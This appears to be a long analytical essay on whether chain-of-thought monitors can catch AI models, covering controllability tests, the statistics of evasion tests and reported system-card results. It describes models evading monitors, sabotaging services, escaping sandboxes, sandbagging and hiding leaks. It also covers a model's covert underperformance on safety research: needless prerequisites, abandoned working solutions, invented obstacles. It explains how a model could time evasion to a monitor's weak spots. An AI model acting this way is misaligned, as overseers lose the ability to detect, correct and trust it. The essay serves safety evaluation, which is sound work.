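Misunderstanding the instructions doesn't explain the low scores. The models scored between 37.8% and 69.3% when asked to control their final output rather than their chain of thought, The Decoder reports. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it, noted the slip in its chain of thought and then used it four more times. Stronger models were also more likely to mention the constraint, even when told not to, which a monitor could easily spot.

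Controllability fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell during reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on maths. Larger open-weight models did somewhat better than small ones, although the effect tapered off.

Length has such a strong effect that a model could look less controllable just by thinking for longer. The GPT-5.4 system card, the first to report controllability, therefore breaks it down by length. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 0.3% of 10,000-character chains of thought, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

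GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% may be so low partly because the model has to keep following the instruction throughout a long chain of thought. Suppose that an instruction applies to every sentence and that 10,000 characters make about 100 sentences. A model with an independent 94.4% chance of complying in each sentence would comply in all 100 only about 0.3% of the time, since 0.944¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003. Real lapses probably come in clusters, so this is not an estimate of GPT-5.4's skill, but it shows that a model can score very badly over a whole chain of thought while controlling any one sentence fairly well. A low score is reassuring if misbehaviour takes pages of reasoning, because one slip may be enough for a monitor to catch it, but much less reassuring if the incriminating thought would fit on a single line.

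OpenAI describes the tasks as proxies for the ideal test, which would check whether models that already pursue misaligned goals can control their reasoning to avoid detection. OpenAI also doesn't know why controllability was so low, so it can't say whether it will stay low, and it treats the test as an early warning.

### No evasions in 300 attempts

Suppose that a tester makes a model attempt evasion 300 times and the monitor catches every attempt. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make this result happen only 5% of the time:

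(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The test therefore gives fairly strong evidence against evasion rates above about 1%. Statisticians approximate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three. But the true rate could still be 1%, in which case about 100 of 10,000 attempts would get past the monitor.

| Independent attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the evasion rate | Misses in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
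|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 300 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. However, a model that succeeds once in every 1,000 attempts has a 74% chance of producing no successes in a test of 300. A single success would raise the upper bound only to about 1.6%.

Testers often run the same task several times, which makes the independence assumption doubtful. If the 300 attempts consist of 30 tasks with ten attempts each, and success depends entirely on the task, the test has only 30 independent trials and its upper bound is about 9.5%. A developer who reports 300 attempts without the number of distinct tasks may be claiming much more precision than the test has.

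The bound also applies only to attempts at evasion. A model that answers a billion questions without trying to hide anything causes no misses, however high its evasion rate would be if it tried. The expected number of misses is the evasion rate multiplied by the number of attempts, and a test of instructed evasion provides no information about how many attempts the model will make.

### A model that chooses its moments

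This calculation works well for a component that fails at random. It assumes that attempts in deployment resemble those in the test, and a model that misbehaves deliberately could break that assumption by waiting for a good opportunity.

Suppose that the monitor has a weakness that shows up in one task in 10,000, and that the model can recognise it. If a tester tells the model to attempt evasion on 300 randomly chosen tasks, there is only a 3% chance that any of them contains the weakness, so the monitor will probably catch every attempt. If the model then handles a million tasks in deployment, it can attempt evasion only on the 100 or so that contain the weakness, and succeed every time. Its evasion rate across all tasks would be 0.01%, well below the 1% bound, but its success rate among its attempts would be 100%.

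More trials would help only if the test includes the kinds of opportunity that deployment offers. If a weakness in the monitor never comes up in the test environment, even a million trials would not bound how often the model could exploit it in deployment. The same is true if the model can tell tests from deployment and acts differently in each. For a control argument, testers should therefore look for the tasks where the monitor is weakest and report the evasion rate on those tasks as well as the average.

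Choosing the right moment is also difficult for the model. It has to recognise an opportunity and hold back the rest of the time, and if that takes a lot of reasoning, the monitor may read it. But recognising an opportunity may sometimes be easy enough to need no written reasoning.

### Inability or lack of effort

A model may also fail a test because the testers didn't bring out everything it can do. The GPT-5.4 system card warns that its capability evaluations give only a lower bound on what the model can do, because more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more. Evasion tests likewise give only a lower bound on a model's ability to evade a monitor.

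The CoT-Control researchers tried to address this by telling models that they were being monitored, which raised controllability by up to four percentage points. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would raise it further, but the gains on the instructions used in the search transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction. This is mild evidence that the inability was real, since a model that only needed the right prompt should have improved on those too. However, The Decoder notes that the study didn't try fine-tuning. This omission matters because Baker and colleagues had already shown that training against a CoT monitor can teach a model to stop mentioning its misbehaviour.

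In the hint experiments, a model might ignore a complex hint because it can't decode it silently, or because it is less inclined to follow it once it has to reason. Dhoot points out that his comparison of hint types can't separate these explanations. He also found that nearly every model could decode every kind of hint almost perfectly when allowed to write out its reasoning. This suggests that the models often could have used a complex hint but didn't. The low rate of hint-following is therefore partly evidence about propensity, which a control argument can't rely on.

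Deliberate underperformance seems an unlikely explanation for the CoT-Control results. A model that was only pretending to fail would have had to fake slips like GPT-5.2's trouble with "XOR", and its chain of thought would probably show at least some planning of the pretence. But this argument assumes that the chain of thought is informative, which the test is supposed to establish. The argument is reasonably convincing for models that are bad at controlling their reasoning in every other respect, and it will become weaker as they improve.

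A model that knows it is being evaluated might also try harder instead of holding back. In CoT-Control, models scored slightly higher when they were told that they were being evaluated for controllability. This is some evidence that they weren't holding back when they knew about the test, but it doesn't show how a model with a reason to hide its ability would respond.

### When a result expires

Even a well-run test's results apply only to the model and monitor tested. METR's early work on monitorability evaluations (January 2026) tested whether models could complete a hidden side task without being caught. Models with longer time horizons, meaning that they could complete tasks that take people longer, were better at both hiding side tasks and monitoring. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily make the system less safe, as long as the monitor improves too.

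Retesting a new model doesn't always give a clear answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking was somewhat less monitorable than GPT-5 Thinking overall, with large declines in two groups of tests. After reading individual cases, staff concluded that much of the decline probably came from the tests themselves, though OpenAI couldn't fully rule out a real change. In one group, for example, the monitor flagged chains of thought that openly used a hint, but the grader counted these as false alarms because it detected no effect on the final answer.

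The CoT-Control scores stayed reassuring for about six months. Then, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was often able to control its chain of thought.

### Whether need guarantees monitorability

The most durable reason for optimism was the idea that a model has to reveal its reasoning when it needs to write in order to do the task. An October 2026 paper challenges this directly. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, argue that a model may need its chain of thought to complete a task without needing it for the part that the monitor is looking for. They distinguish four levels of need, which they illustrate with a model that cheats on a coding task:

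| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may not need a chain of thought at all | The task is easy, and the model simply writes in the answers that the tests expect |
| 1 | The model needs a chain of thought to reach its answer | It has to reason to discover that the task is too hard, but then cheats in a simple way that takes no planning |
| 2 | It needs the chain of thought to process the property being monitored | The idea of cheating influences its reasoning at several points, but no step is specifically about cheating |
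| 3.m | It needs at least m consecutive steps devoted mainly to that property | The cheat is so complicated that the model has to plan it at length |

They tested the lower levels on harmless tasks. Models had to diagnose patients from their records or guess an athlete's Olympic sport from details such as height and weight. The researchers removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still gave the correct answer. If p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the detail and p₀ the rate without it, then the detail must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

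R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For instance, if a model is right in 50% of runs when it knows the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't, then R = (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 20%. The monitorability score is the share of correct answers whose chain of thought uses that detail, divided by R and capped at 1. If 2% do, the score is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1. To make sure that the model needed to write out its reasoning, the researchers also looked separately at cases where it had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a chain of thought.

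In those cases, the model can't have reached its answer beforehand and then rationalised it. Yet Qwen3-8B scored close to zero on two details in a thyroid diagnosis task. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a record entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the chains of thought almost never used either as a reason. In another medical task, the model also left out the influence of age and sex far too often.

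Most of the influence of these details worked through the written reasoning, even though the text didn't mention them. To test whether the model took them into account only at the end, the researchers let it reason without the detail and inserted the detail once the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. The failures are therefore at least level 2.

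The largest model in the experiment had 31 billion parameters, and none of the behaviour was harmful. The researchers assume that a detail with a sizeable effect is important enough for a monitorable chain of thought to mention, which is debatable when the detail only tips close decisions. They also have no reliable way to identify answers that a detail did not influence, so a model could get a perfect score by citing every detail every time. Despite these limits, the experiment refutes the general claim that a model's chain of thought must be monitorable if the model needs it to do the task, because one good counterexample is enough.

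The finding is compatible with the results of Emmons and colleagues. Bürger and colleagues think it very likely that those experiments reached level 3.m, where the model needs many steps for the reasoning it must hide to evade the monitor. They suggest that monitoring works at that level if m is large enough, though they haven't tested this.

This matters for Schulz's safety case, which asks whether a model could cause the harm without its chain of thought. Showing that it couldn't establishes only level 1. That may not matter much for self-exfiltration, because a model would probably have to plan its escape at length, giving a monitor plenty to read. Harms that consist of biased judgement are more worrying, and look much more like the thyroid task. A model that reviews safety research could be a little too generous to some results and too harsh on others, and each review could require long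 written reasoning that never mentions the bias.

The levels also bear on whether a model could choose when to misbehave. Bürger and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that pretends to share its developer's goals during training. If it can easily tell whether it is in training, it may need a chain of thought to understand a complicated request but not to decide how to behave. A monitor could then read all the reasoning the model needed to write out and still miss that decision.

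### What a successful monitor proves

When a monitor catches a model, that doesn't show that the chain of thought helped. For example, Li and colleagues (November 2026) gave DeepSeek-14B questions along with a false claim that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. A monitor that saw the question, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer then judged whether the claim had changed the model's answer. It was right in all 22 cases. But a rule that used only the final answer would also have been right in all 22, because every changed answer was the one the expert had supposedly endorsed.

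In METR's January study, giving monitors access to the model's reasoning raised the rate at which they caught GPT-5 by more than 50 percentage points, but had a much smaller effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR suggests that this could be because it had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, or because monitors caught Claude very often even without seeing its reasoning. If a monitor can catch a model from its actions alone, the model's failure to evade the monitor reveals little about whether it could hide its reasoning. Testers can check for this by running the same cases with a monitor that sees only the model's actions.

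Readable reasoning doesn't guarantee detection either. In the security study that Li and colleagues use to separate faithfulness from monitorability, the jury of AI models labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that certain characters would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury unanimously accepted this, although the functions all stop at the same character, so the overflow couldn't happen in the way the model described. An independent human expert who saw the same material agreed moderately well with the human labels, so the jury had the information it needed but failed to use it. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors, but they add that once monitors surpass people, agreement with human judgements will no longer be enough to validate them. Testers will then need other evidence, such as the result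 of running a reported attack.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about CoT oversight should list each link in the argument and state whether tests supported it, tests failed to support it, or the author assumed it. They also want authors to specify how someone could test each assumed link. If any link is only assumed, the conclusion is conditional. Under this rule, the claim that GPT-5.4 Thinking couldn't hide misbehaviour from a CoT monitor would be conditional. CoT-Control tested whether the model could follow instructions about the style and wording of its reasoning, and in long chains of thought it almost never could. The claim assumes that a model that fails at this would also fail to hide a harmful plan. Testing that assumption would take an evasion test that gives the model something to hide.

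## What does it show when a model succeeds in evading a monitor?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes several evasion tests that did give the model something to hide. In some of them, Astra carried out a forbidden task without the monitor noticing. The system card reports a "substantial decrease" in Astra's CoT monitorability compared with earlier models.

A successful evasion is easier to interpret than a failed one. When a model fails 300 times, it may have been holding back, or the testers may have picked the wrong tasks. But a model can't fake an ability it doesn't have, so if Astra gets a plan past a competent monitor, that shows it can, whatever it believed about the test. The main alternative explanation is that the monitor was poor. OpenAI partly addresses this by running most of the same tests on its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which evaded CoT monitors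 much less often.

### Control over the chain of thought

The most quoted result comes from CoT-Control, the test suite that gave reassuring scores in March. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction about its reasoning only 1.7% of the time. Sol managed 16.1%, and Astra reached 60.9%. OpenAI found an increase in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction, so one unusually easy instruction can't explain the result.

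The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured controllability separately and got 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. The size of the jump evidently depends a lot on the test. Transformer, an AI news outlet, describes a test in which researchers told models to answer a question while reasoning about something else, which only Astra managed to do.

The change in skill may be more gradual than these percentages suggest, because a single lapse fails a whole chain of thought. Suppose that a 1,000-token chain has 50 sentences, that the instruction applies to each of them, and that lapses are independent. The scores would then correspond to lapses in about 8% of sentences for GPT-5.5, 4% for Sol and 1% for Astra. On the same assumptions, Astra would follow the instruction throughout a chain four times as long only about 14% of the time, since 0.609⁴ ≈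 0.14. UK AISI also found that controllability fell significantly over longer stretches of reasoning. A monitor therefore still has a decent chance of catching misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

Nobody has fully explained the increase. Reinforcement learning made Astra better at controlling its reasoning, the opposite of what OpenAI had found in March. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought through grading, and quite confident that changes to the architecture aren't responsible. It has found that controllability rises with no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing a chain of thought. If both come from general improvements in capability, other developers should expect the same problem.

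### Lower monitorability without any push to hide

OpenAI also ran the standard monitorability tests from Guan and colleagues' study. It compared a CoT-only monitor, an action-only monitor and a full-context monitor, which reads both the reasoning and the actions. OpenAI uses full-context monitors in production.

The CoT-only monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. The full-context monitor also did worse on Astra at most output lengths, while the action-only monitor did better.

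Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, which often omit the evidence the monitor needs. In three of the test environments, the gap between Astra and Sol largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. This is only mildly reassuring, because a deployed model doesn't adjust the length of its reasoning to suit its monitor. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower than Sol in almost every environment.

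In two environments, one about destructive actions and one about health questions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it reasoned at length. A change to the prompt shifted its answers, but the reason in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change. This resembles the thyroid diagnoses in Bürger and colleagues' experiment.

The models' wording also mattered. When Astra cheated on impossible coding tasks, it often described the trick as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate obfuscation, but a monitor can lose evidence just because a model becomes more inclined to describe its own behaviour charitably. UK AISI found that Astra's reasoning was also more compressed than earlier models' reasoning. People could generally follow it, but it contained more phrases with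 no clear meaning.

The better action-only scores are partly good news, because Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them. But in one test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra was easier to catch only because it hid the leak less skilfully. OpenAI notes that Astra was no less intent on hiding the leak.

The monitor in these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, was older and less capable than the model whose reasoning it read. A stronger monitor might therefore reverse part of the decline, but it would not help much where the chain of thought is empty.

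### Tests in which Astra had something to hide

The evasion tests varied Astra's task, what testers told it about the monitor, and what the monitor could read. One test used a honeypot, a target that testers plant to see whether a model will attack it. Astra seldom attacked on its own, so OpenAI had to instruct it to.

| Forbidden task | What testers told Astra about monitoring | CoT-only monitor | Monitor that also read the actions |
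|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a honeypot | Nothing | Caught 100% | Caught 100% |
| Attack a honeypot | A CoT monitor is watching | Caught substantially fewer | Caught 100% |
| Attack a honeypot | Hide this from the monitor | Caught fewer still | Caught 100% |
| Sabotage copies of OpenAI's internal services during a coding task | Hide this from the monitor | Astra evaded it much more often than Sol did | Evasion close to zero |
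| Escape a sandbox during a coding task | Hide this from the monitor | Astra evaded it, especially at low reasoning effort | No successful evasions |
| Underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge | Avoid detection | Caught under 11% | Production monitor caught almost none |
| Underperform on software engineering | Avoid detection | Caught none | Production monitor caught 2.1% |

Monitors that could see the actions did very well against sabotage, escape and attacks on the honeypot, because the actions themselves are incriminating. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, leaves only a worse answer, which looks much like an honest failure. The chain of thought is often the only evidence of intent in these cases, so losing it weakens monitoring most there. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

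The test on dangerous knowledge also helps to show whether a monitor missed evidence that was in the model's reasoning or had little evidence to find. Astra and Sol both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when asked. A CoT monitor built to look for sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, even when testers had told Sol to avoid detection, but the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of them. Sol's reasoning evidently contained the evidence, so a better production monitor could catch these errors. With Astra, even the specialised monitor caught fewer than 11%, which suggests that most of the evidence was no longer in the text.

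The 2.1% figure is much less precise than it looks because the software test had only 50 tasks with three attempts at each, so 2.1% represents three runs at most. The figure is still low enough to rule out a good catch rate.

The sabotage test also revealed a problem with OpenAI's production system, which sorts alerts by priority and pages the security team only for the highest. Astra sometimes avoided triggering a highest-priority alert, even when the system raised a less urgent one. Such a run counts as a detection, but it may have to be counted as a failure in a safety case because the response could come too late. Astra's success against the specialised full-context monitor was "close to zero" but not zero, since OpenAI describes one run in which Astra got past it.

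Another test asked Astra to solve a maths problem secretly while doing a software task. OpenAI chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved some problems that Sol could no longer solve under these conditions, but a full-context monitor told to look for irrelevant maths caught it every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can't yet reason steganographically, and that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that doesn't require a chain of thought.

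That inference goes somewhat too far. The maths test is good evidence about misbehaviour that itself takes a long calculation, which Bürger and colleagues would place at level 3.m with a large m. It tells us little about cases where a model needs to write a lot to do its assigned work but very little to do it badly. The monitor also had information about what to look for, which monitors in ordinary use often lack.

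OpenAI tested whether a model could distort a monitorability test. When testers asked Astra to be less monitorable, the monitor caught less of its cheating on coding tasks than when they asked it to be more monitorable. Sol showed no such difference. Astra seemed unable to make itself more monitorable than usual, but a model could still mislead its developer by behaving normally in the test and revealing less in deployment.

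### GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon

The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. thezvi quotes OpenAI's summary that it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of evaluation awareness. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

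thezvi concludes that OpenAI's CoT monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters. For underperformance, the September results largely bear him out. For sabotage, the conclusion is premature, at least while the monitor can also see what the model does.

Other developers have reported similar concerns, though in less detail. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, updated in October, notes that Anthropic has raised them particularly about its Mythos-class models, citing the system cards for Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. It also reports that Google DeepMind describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", although Google DeepMind found the chain of thought legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. That finding concerns what Argon does unprompted, so it doesn't establish what Argon could hide if asked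 to. These statements suggest that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI, but they don't show whether Mythos 5.1 or Argon could match Astra's evasion.

### What a successful evasion refutes

A successful evasion most clearly undermines the claim that the model cannot evade its monitor. One well-documented case refutes that claim for the model, monitor and conditions tested. A developer can still make a narrower claim with decent evidence, such as that Astra can't evade a full-context monitor when attacking the honeypot.

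The results also undermine the inference from a clean chain of thought to good intentions. How much a clean record proves depends on how often the monitor would have caught the behaviour. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is underperforming on purpose, and that the monitor never raises a false alarm. With a monitor that catches 99% of such runs, a clean run reduces the probability to about 0.1%:

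(0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90) ≈ 0.001

With a monitor that catches only 11%, the corresponding figure is 9%:

(0.10 × 0.89) / (0.10 × 0.89 + 0.90) ≈ 0.09

If a model can evade a monitor, the developer learns almost nothing from a run in which the monitor flags nothing. This weakens any evidence of good alignment that comes from reading the model's reasoning and finding nothing wrong.

Other claims about monitoring still hold after a successful evasion. Monitoring clearly catches some misbehaviour, since the CoT-only monitor caught every successful honeypot attack when Astra knew nothing about the monitor. Models also sometimes misbehave without hiding their reasoning. In UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. In a subset of runs more likely to produce this behaviour, Astra considered scope in its chain of thought every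 time and often went ahead anyway, so a monitor reading that reasoning would have plenty of evidence.

Nor does an instructed evasion show that a model normally tries to evade anyone. OpenAI relies heavily on this point.

### The reply that Astra could but doesn't

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published alongside the system card, explains that the company's findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI's alignment tests suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. On this view, controllability and evasion are capabilities, and the model's propensity to use them is what matters for deployment.

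OpenAI has some good evidence on its side. It had Astra and Sol continue 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff in a simulated environment, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In a separate test by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 (36%) for Sol.

A high controllability score is also only indirect evidence that a model can evade a monitor. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, the CoT-Control paper, uses controllability as a proxy because deliberate evasion is hard to measure directly. The models of the time seemed to have no reason to evade, and might have failed even if they had one, perhaps because they reported their own behaviour honestly. Sol scored about nine times as high as GPT-5.5 on controllability, and 48% in UK AISI's version, yet when it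 was told to underperform on dangerous-knowledge questions, a CoT monitor still caught it nearly every time. Astra's much higher score didn't enable it to hide the maths. A developer therefore can't predict a model's evasion rate from its controllability score alone.

The evidence on propensity is weaker than it first appears, though. The count of 34 flags against 73 comes from a monitor, and Astra's behaviour is harder for a full-context monitor to identify in most of the standard tests. Some of the fall could therefore be misbehaviour that went undetected. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because many of the serious cases involve visible actions like deleting someone's data. Apollo didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because Astra mentioned so often that it was being evaluated and because Apollo had so little time for testing.

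The honeypot results may also reflect Astra's propensity to evade monitoring, not just its capability. Astra became harder to catch when testers told it that a CoT monitor was watching, even though nobody had asked it to hide. Testers had instructed it to make the attack, so this doesn't show that Astra would misbehave of its own accord, but it does suggest that once Astra is doing something incriminating, it may conceal it without being told to. In the underperformance test on dangerous knowledge, however, mentioning the monitor made no real difference, and the catch rate fell sharply only when testers told Astra to avoid detection.

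A control argument assumes that the model might try to evade the monitor, so even perfect evidence that it doesn't try couldn't save the argument. That evidence may be a good reply, but it turns the case into an argument that the model is trustworthy.

The distinction matters because developers add monitoring partly in case they are wrong about alignment. If the evidence for alignment turns out to be wrong, the monitor has to work without it. So a developer can't excuse a weak monitor by pointing to good alignment and also count that monitor as protection if alignment fails.

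### How much a second monitor helps

A safety case rarely relies on only one monitor, so the effect of a successful evasion depends on what else could catch the attempt. For example, if a CoT monitor misses 5% of harmful attempts and a second monitor misses 20% of those, then 1% of harmful attempts (0.05 × 0.20) get past both.

A new model that is much better at controlling its reasoning might raise the CoT monitor's miss rate to 60%. If the second monitor still misses 20% of the attempts that reach it, 12% of all attempts pass both monitors. If the second monitor also gets worse and misses 60%, 36% pass.

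| CoT monitor misses | Second monitor misses, of the remainder | Attempts that pass both | Per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 100 |
| 60% | 20% | 12% | 1,200 |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 3,600 |

The second monitor still helps in every row, but a safety case that needed the 1% figure fails by a factor of 12 even if the second monitor works as well as before.

Better alignment can make up for weaker monitoring, but only if the new model attempts harm much less often. The number of harmful attempts that get through is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that pass. If the new model makes half as many attempts, but 12% of them pass instead of 1%, six times as many get through. To keep that number from rising, the new model would have to make one-twelfth as many attempts. The developer also has to be confident that the improvement is large enough.

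The second monitor's miss rate is the hardest number to get right. The relevant rate is how often it misses attempts that the CoT monitor has already missed, which may be much harder to catch than average. A developer who tests the two monitors separately and multiplies their overall miss rates is assuming that they fail independently. That assumption is doubtful if both monitors read the chain of thought, or if both are copies of the same model with the same blind spots.

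For Astra, the share of cases that would get past monitoring varies greatly with the kind of harm, so a single figure for the whole monitoring system would hide the difference. If the full-context monitor catches 99% of the sabotage attempts that a CoT-only monitor misses, then only 0.6% of attempts get past both, even when the CoT-only monitor misses 60%. For underperformance on software tasks, the CoT-only monitor caught none and the first layer of production monitoring caught 2.1%, so nearly 98% of cases would get past both.

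### Underperformance that nobody asked for

Some OpenAI staff noticed before Astra's release that the model did poor work on safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI published its investigation of this "covert underperformance" on 4 November 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that researchers first noticed the pattern on 20 August. One of them was using Astra on a project to evaluate sabotage by models. The project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

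In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI describes Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

To test whether the subject of the work was the cause, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. It then scored the work against a list of requirements that Astra couldn't see. Astra met about 10% of the requirements in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Sol's rates were essentially the same for both.

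OpenAI then excluded various runs to see what accounted for the difference, as IT之家 reports:

| Runs included | Gap in items completed |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 percentage points |
| Excluding explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also excluding runs where the chain of thought showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also excluding runs where the chain of thought expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

More than three-quarters of the gap remained after OpenAI removed every run in which Astra refused or visibly decided to hold back. A monitor looking for such decisions would have missed most of the gap.

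Strategic evasion means that a model has an aim, recognises that someone might stop it and hides what it is doing for that reason. Astra's half-hearted work on safety research doesn't establish this, because a model can also work that way when its training has made it wary of anything that resembles a harmful request, as many safety research tasks do. Such a model might never form a plan that its chain of thought could reveal. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, suggests that Astra finds the tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation.

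OpenAI searched a large body of Astra's reasoning and found no evidence that the model was trying to disguise its abilities, influence decisions about its deployment or strategically obstruct research. This is only partly reassuring, because the search relied on the chain of thought, which often didn't show what was happening. OpenAI accepts that it can't exclude motives that Astra never wrote down.

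Training somehow produced the behaviour. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, IT之家 reports. In some tests, one of OpenAI's automated graders rated covert underperformance above both an open refusal and a complete answer. OpenAI hasn't established that this grader was the cause. If it was, the model learned to conceal things without anyone intending to teach it to.

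The miss counts against the monitor whatever the model's motive, because the premise about detection also covers behaviour the model didn't plan. An overcautious model that leaves work incomplete without disclosing it could do some of the same damage as a scheming one. A researcher who receives that work may conclude that a promising technique fails, or that a model is less dangerous than it is. OpenAI's threat assessment for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, raises concerns about corrupted research that looks like ordinary work and causes no immediate harm.

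Frustrated users, and then a controlled comparison, exposed the problem. A single run would not have revealed it, because a model that completes 10% of a hard task looks much like one that completes 16%. The difference shows up only across many matched runs, so a monitor that judges each run separately will miss it. Developers who want to catch this kind of failure will have to compare results across runs as well as read the model's reasoning.

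The chain of thought did contain a useful clue, since the gap nearly vanished once OpenAI excluded every run with even a brief ethical doubt. But such doubts appeared in 7.9% of chains of thought for safety-related requests in everyday use, while an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user appeared in 0.25% of requests. A monitor that flagged every doubt would raise about 30 alerts for each of those decisions. That is far too many alerts to treat each one as misbehaviour, but flagging doubts might be a sensible way to choose which work a second model should redo.

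## Do test results carry over to the monitoring of deployed models?

They carry over only in part. An evasion test usually measures one monitor on transcripts that testers chose, whereas the claim that a deployed model is adequately monitored describes a whole system. The monitor has to be running on the relevant traffic and has to see enough of each session. People then have to find the real alarms among the false ones and act while they can still prevent the harm. As a rough formula:

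share of harmful sessions stopped = coverage × detection rate × share of alarms reviewed × share of responses that come in time

Suppose a monitor covers 85% of traffic and flags 90% of the harmful sessions it reads. Staff review half of the alarms and act in time on 80% of the real ones they review. The system then stops 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 ≈ 31% of harmful sessions, though a test report might give only the 90% figure. Even the 31% may be too high if a model can choose where to misbehave, because the formula treats the four factors as independent.

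### Ten harmful sessions in a million

Testers need plenty of misbehaviour to measure a true positive rate, but deployment should contain very little. Take a monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, which gives a g-mean² of 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89. In a test with 100 harmful runs and 100 clean ones, it raises 90 true alarms and one false one. Now suppose that the developer runs it on a million real sessions, of which 10 are harmful:

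true alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Detecting every real case would barely help, because reviewers would still have 10,000 false alarms to sort from 10 true ones. The monitor performs as well as it did in the test, with the same g-mean², so that score is a poor guide to the reviewers' workload.

Ten in a million is a plausible rate. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model might have been able to reach the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, according to the security company Sophos. That is about 21 per million runs. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would have raised about 1,400 false alarms on the same runs.

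Suppose reviewers have time to read only 500 alarms per million sessions. If they pick at random from the 10,009 alarms above, they will read about 5% of them and find 0.45 harmful sessions on average. That is 4.5% of the harmful sessions, compared with the 90% detected in the test. The developer can do better by raising the monitor's alarm threshold. The table shows how this might work, with invented detection rates.

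| False alarm rate | Harmful sessions flagged, of 10 | g-mean² | Alarms in a million sessions | Harmful sessions that reviewers find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 0.89 | About 10,000 | 0.45 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 0.70 | About 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 0.05% | 5 | 0.50 | About 500 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 3 | 0.30 | About 100 | 3 |

The setting with the best test score finds the fewest harmful sessions, and the most useful setting has a mediocre score. A developer therefore needs to know the detection rate at the false alarm rate its staff can handle. Small tests can't measure this, because by the rule of three, showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 independent harmless runs with no false alarms.

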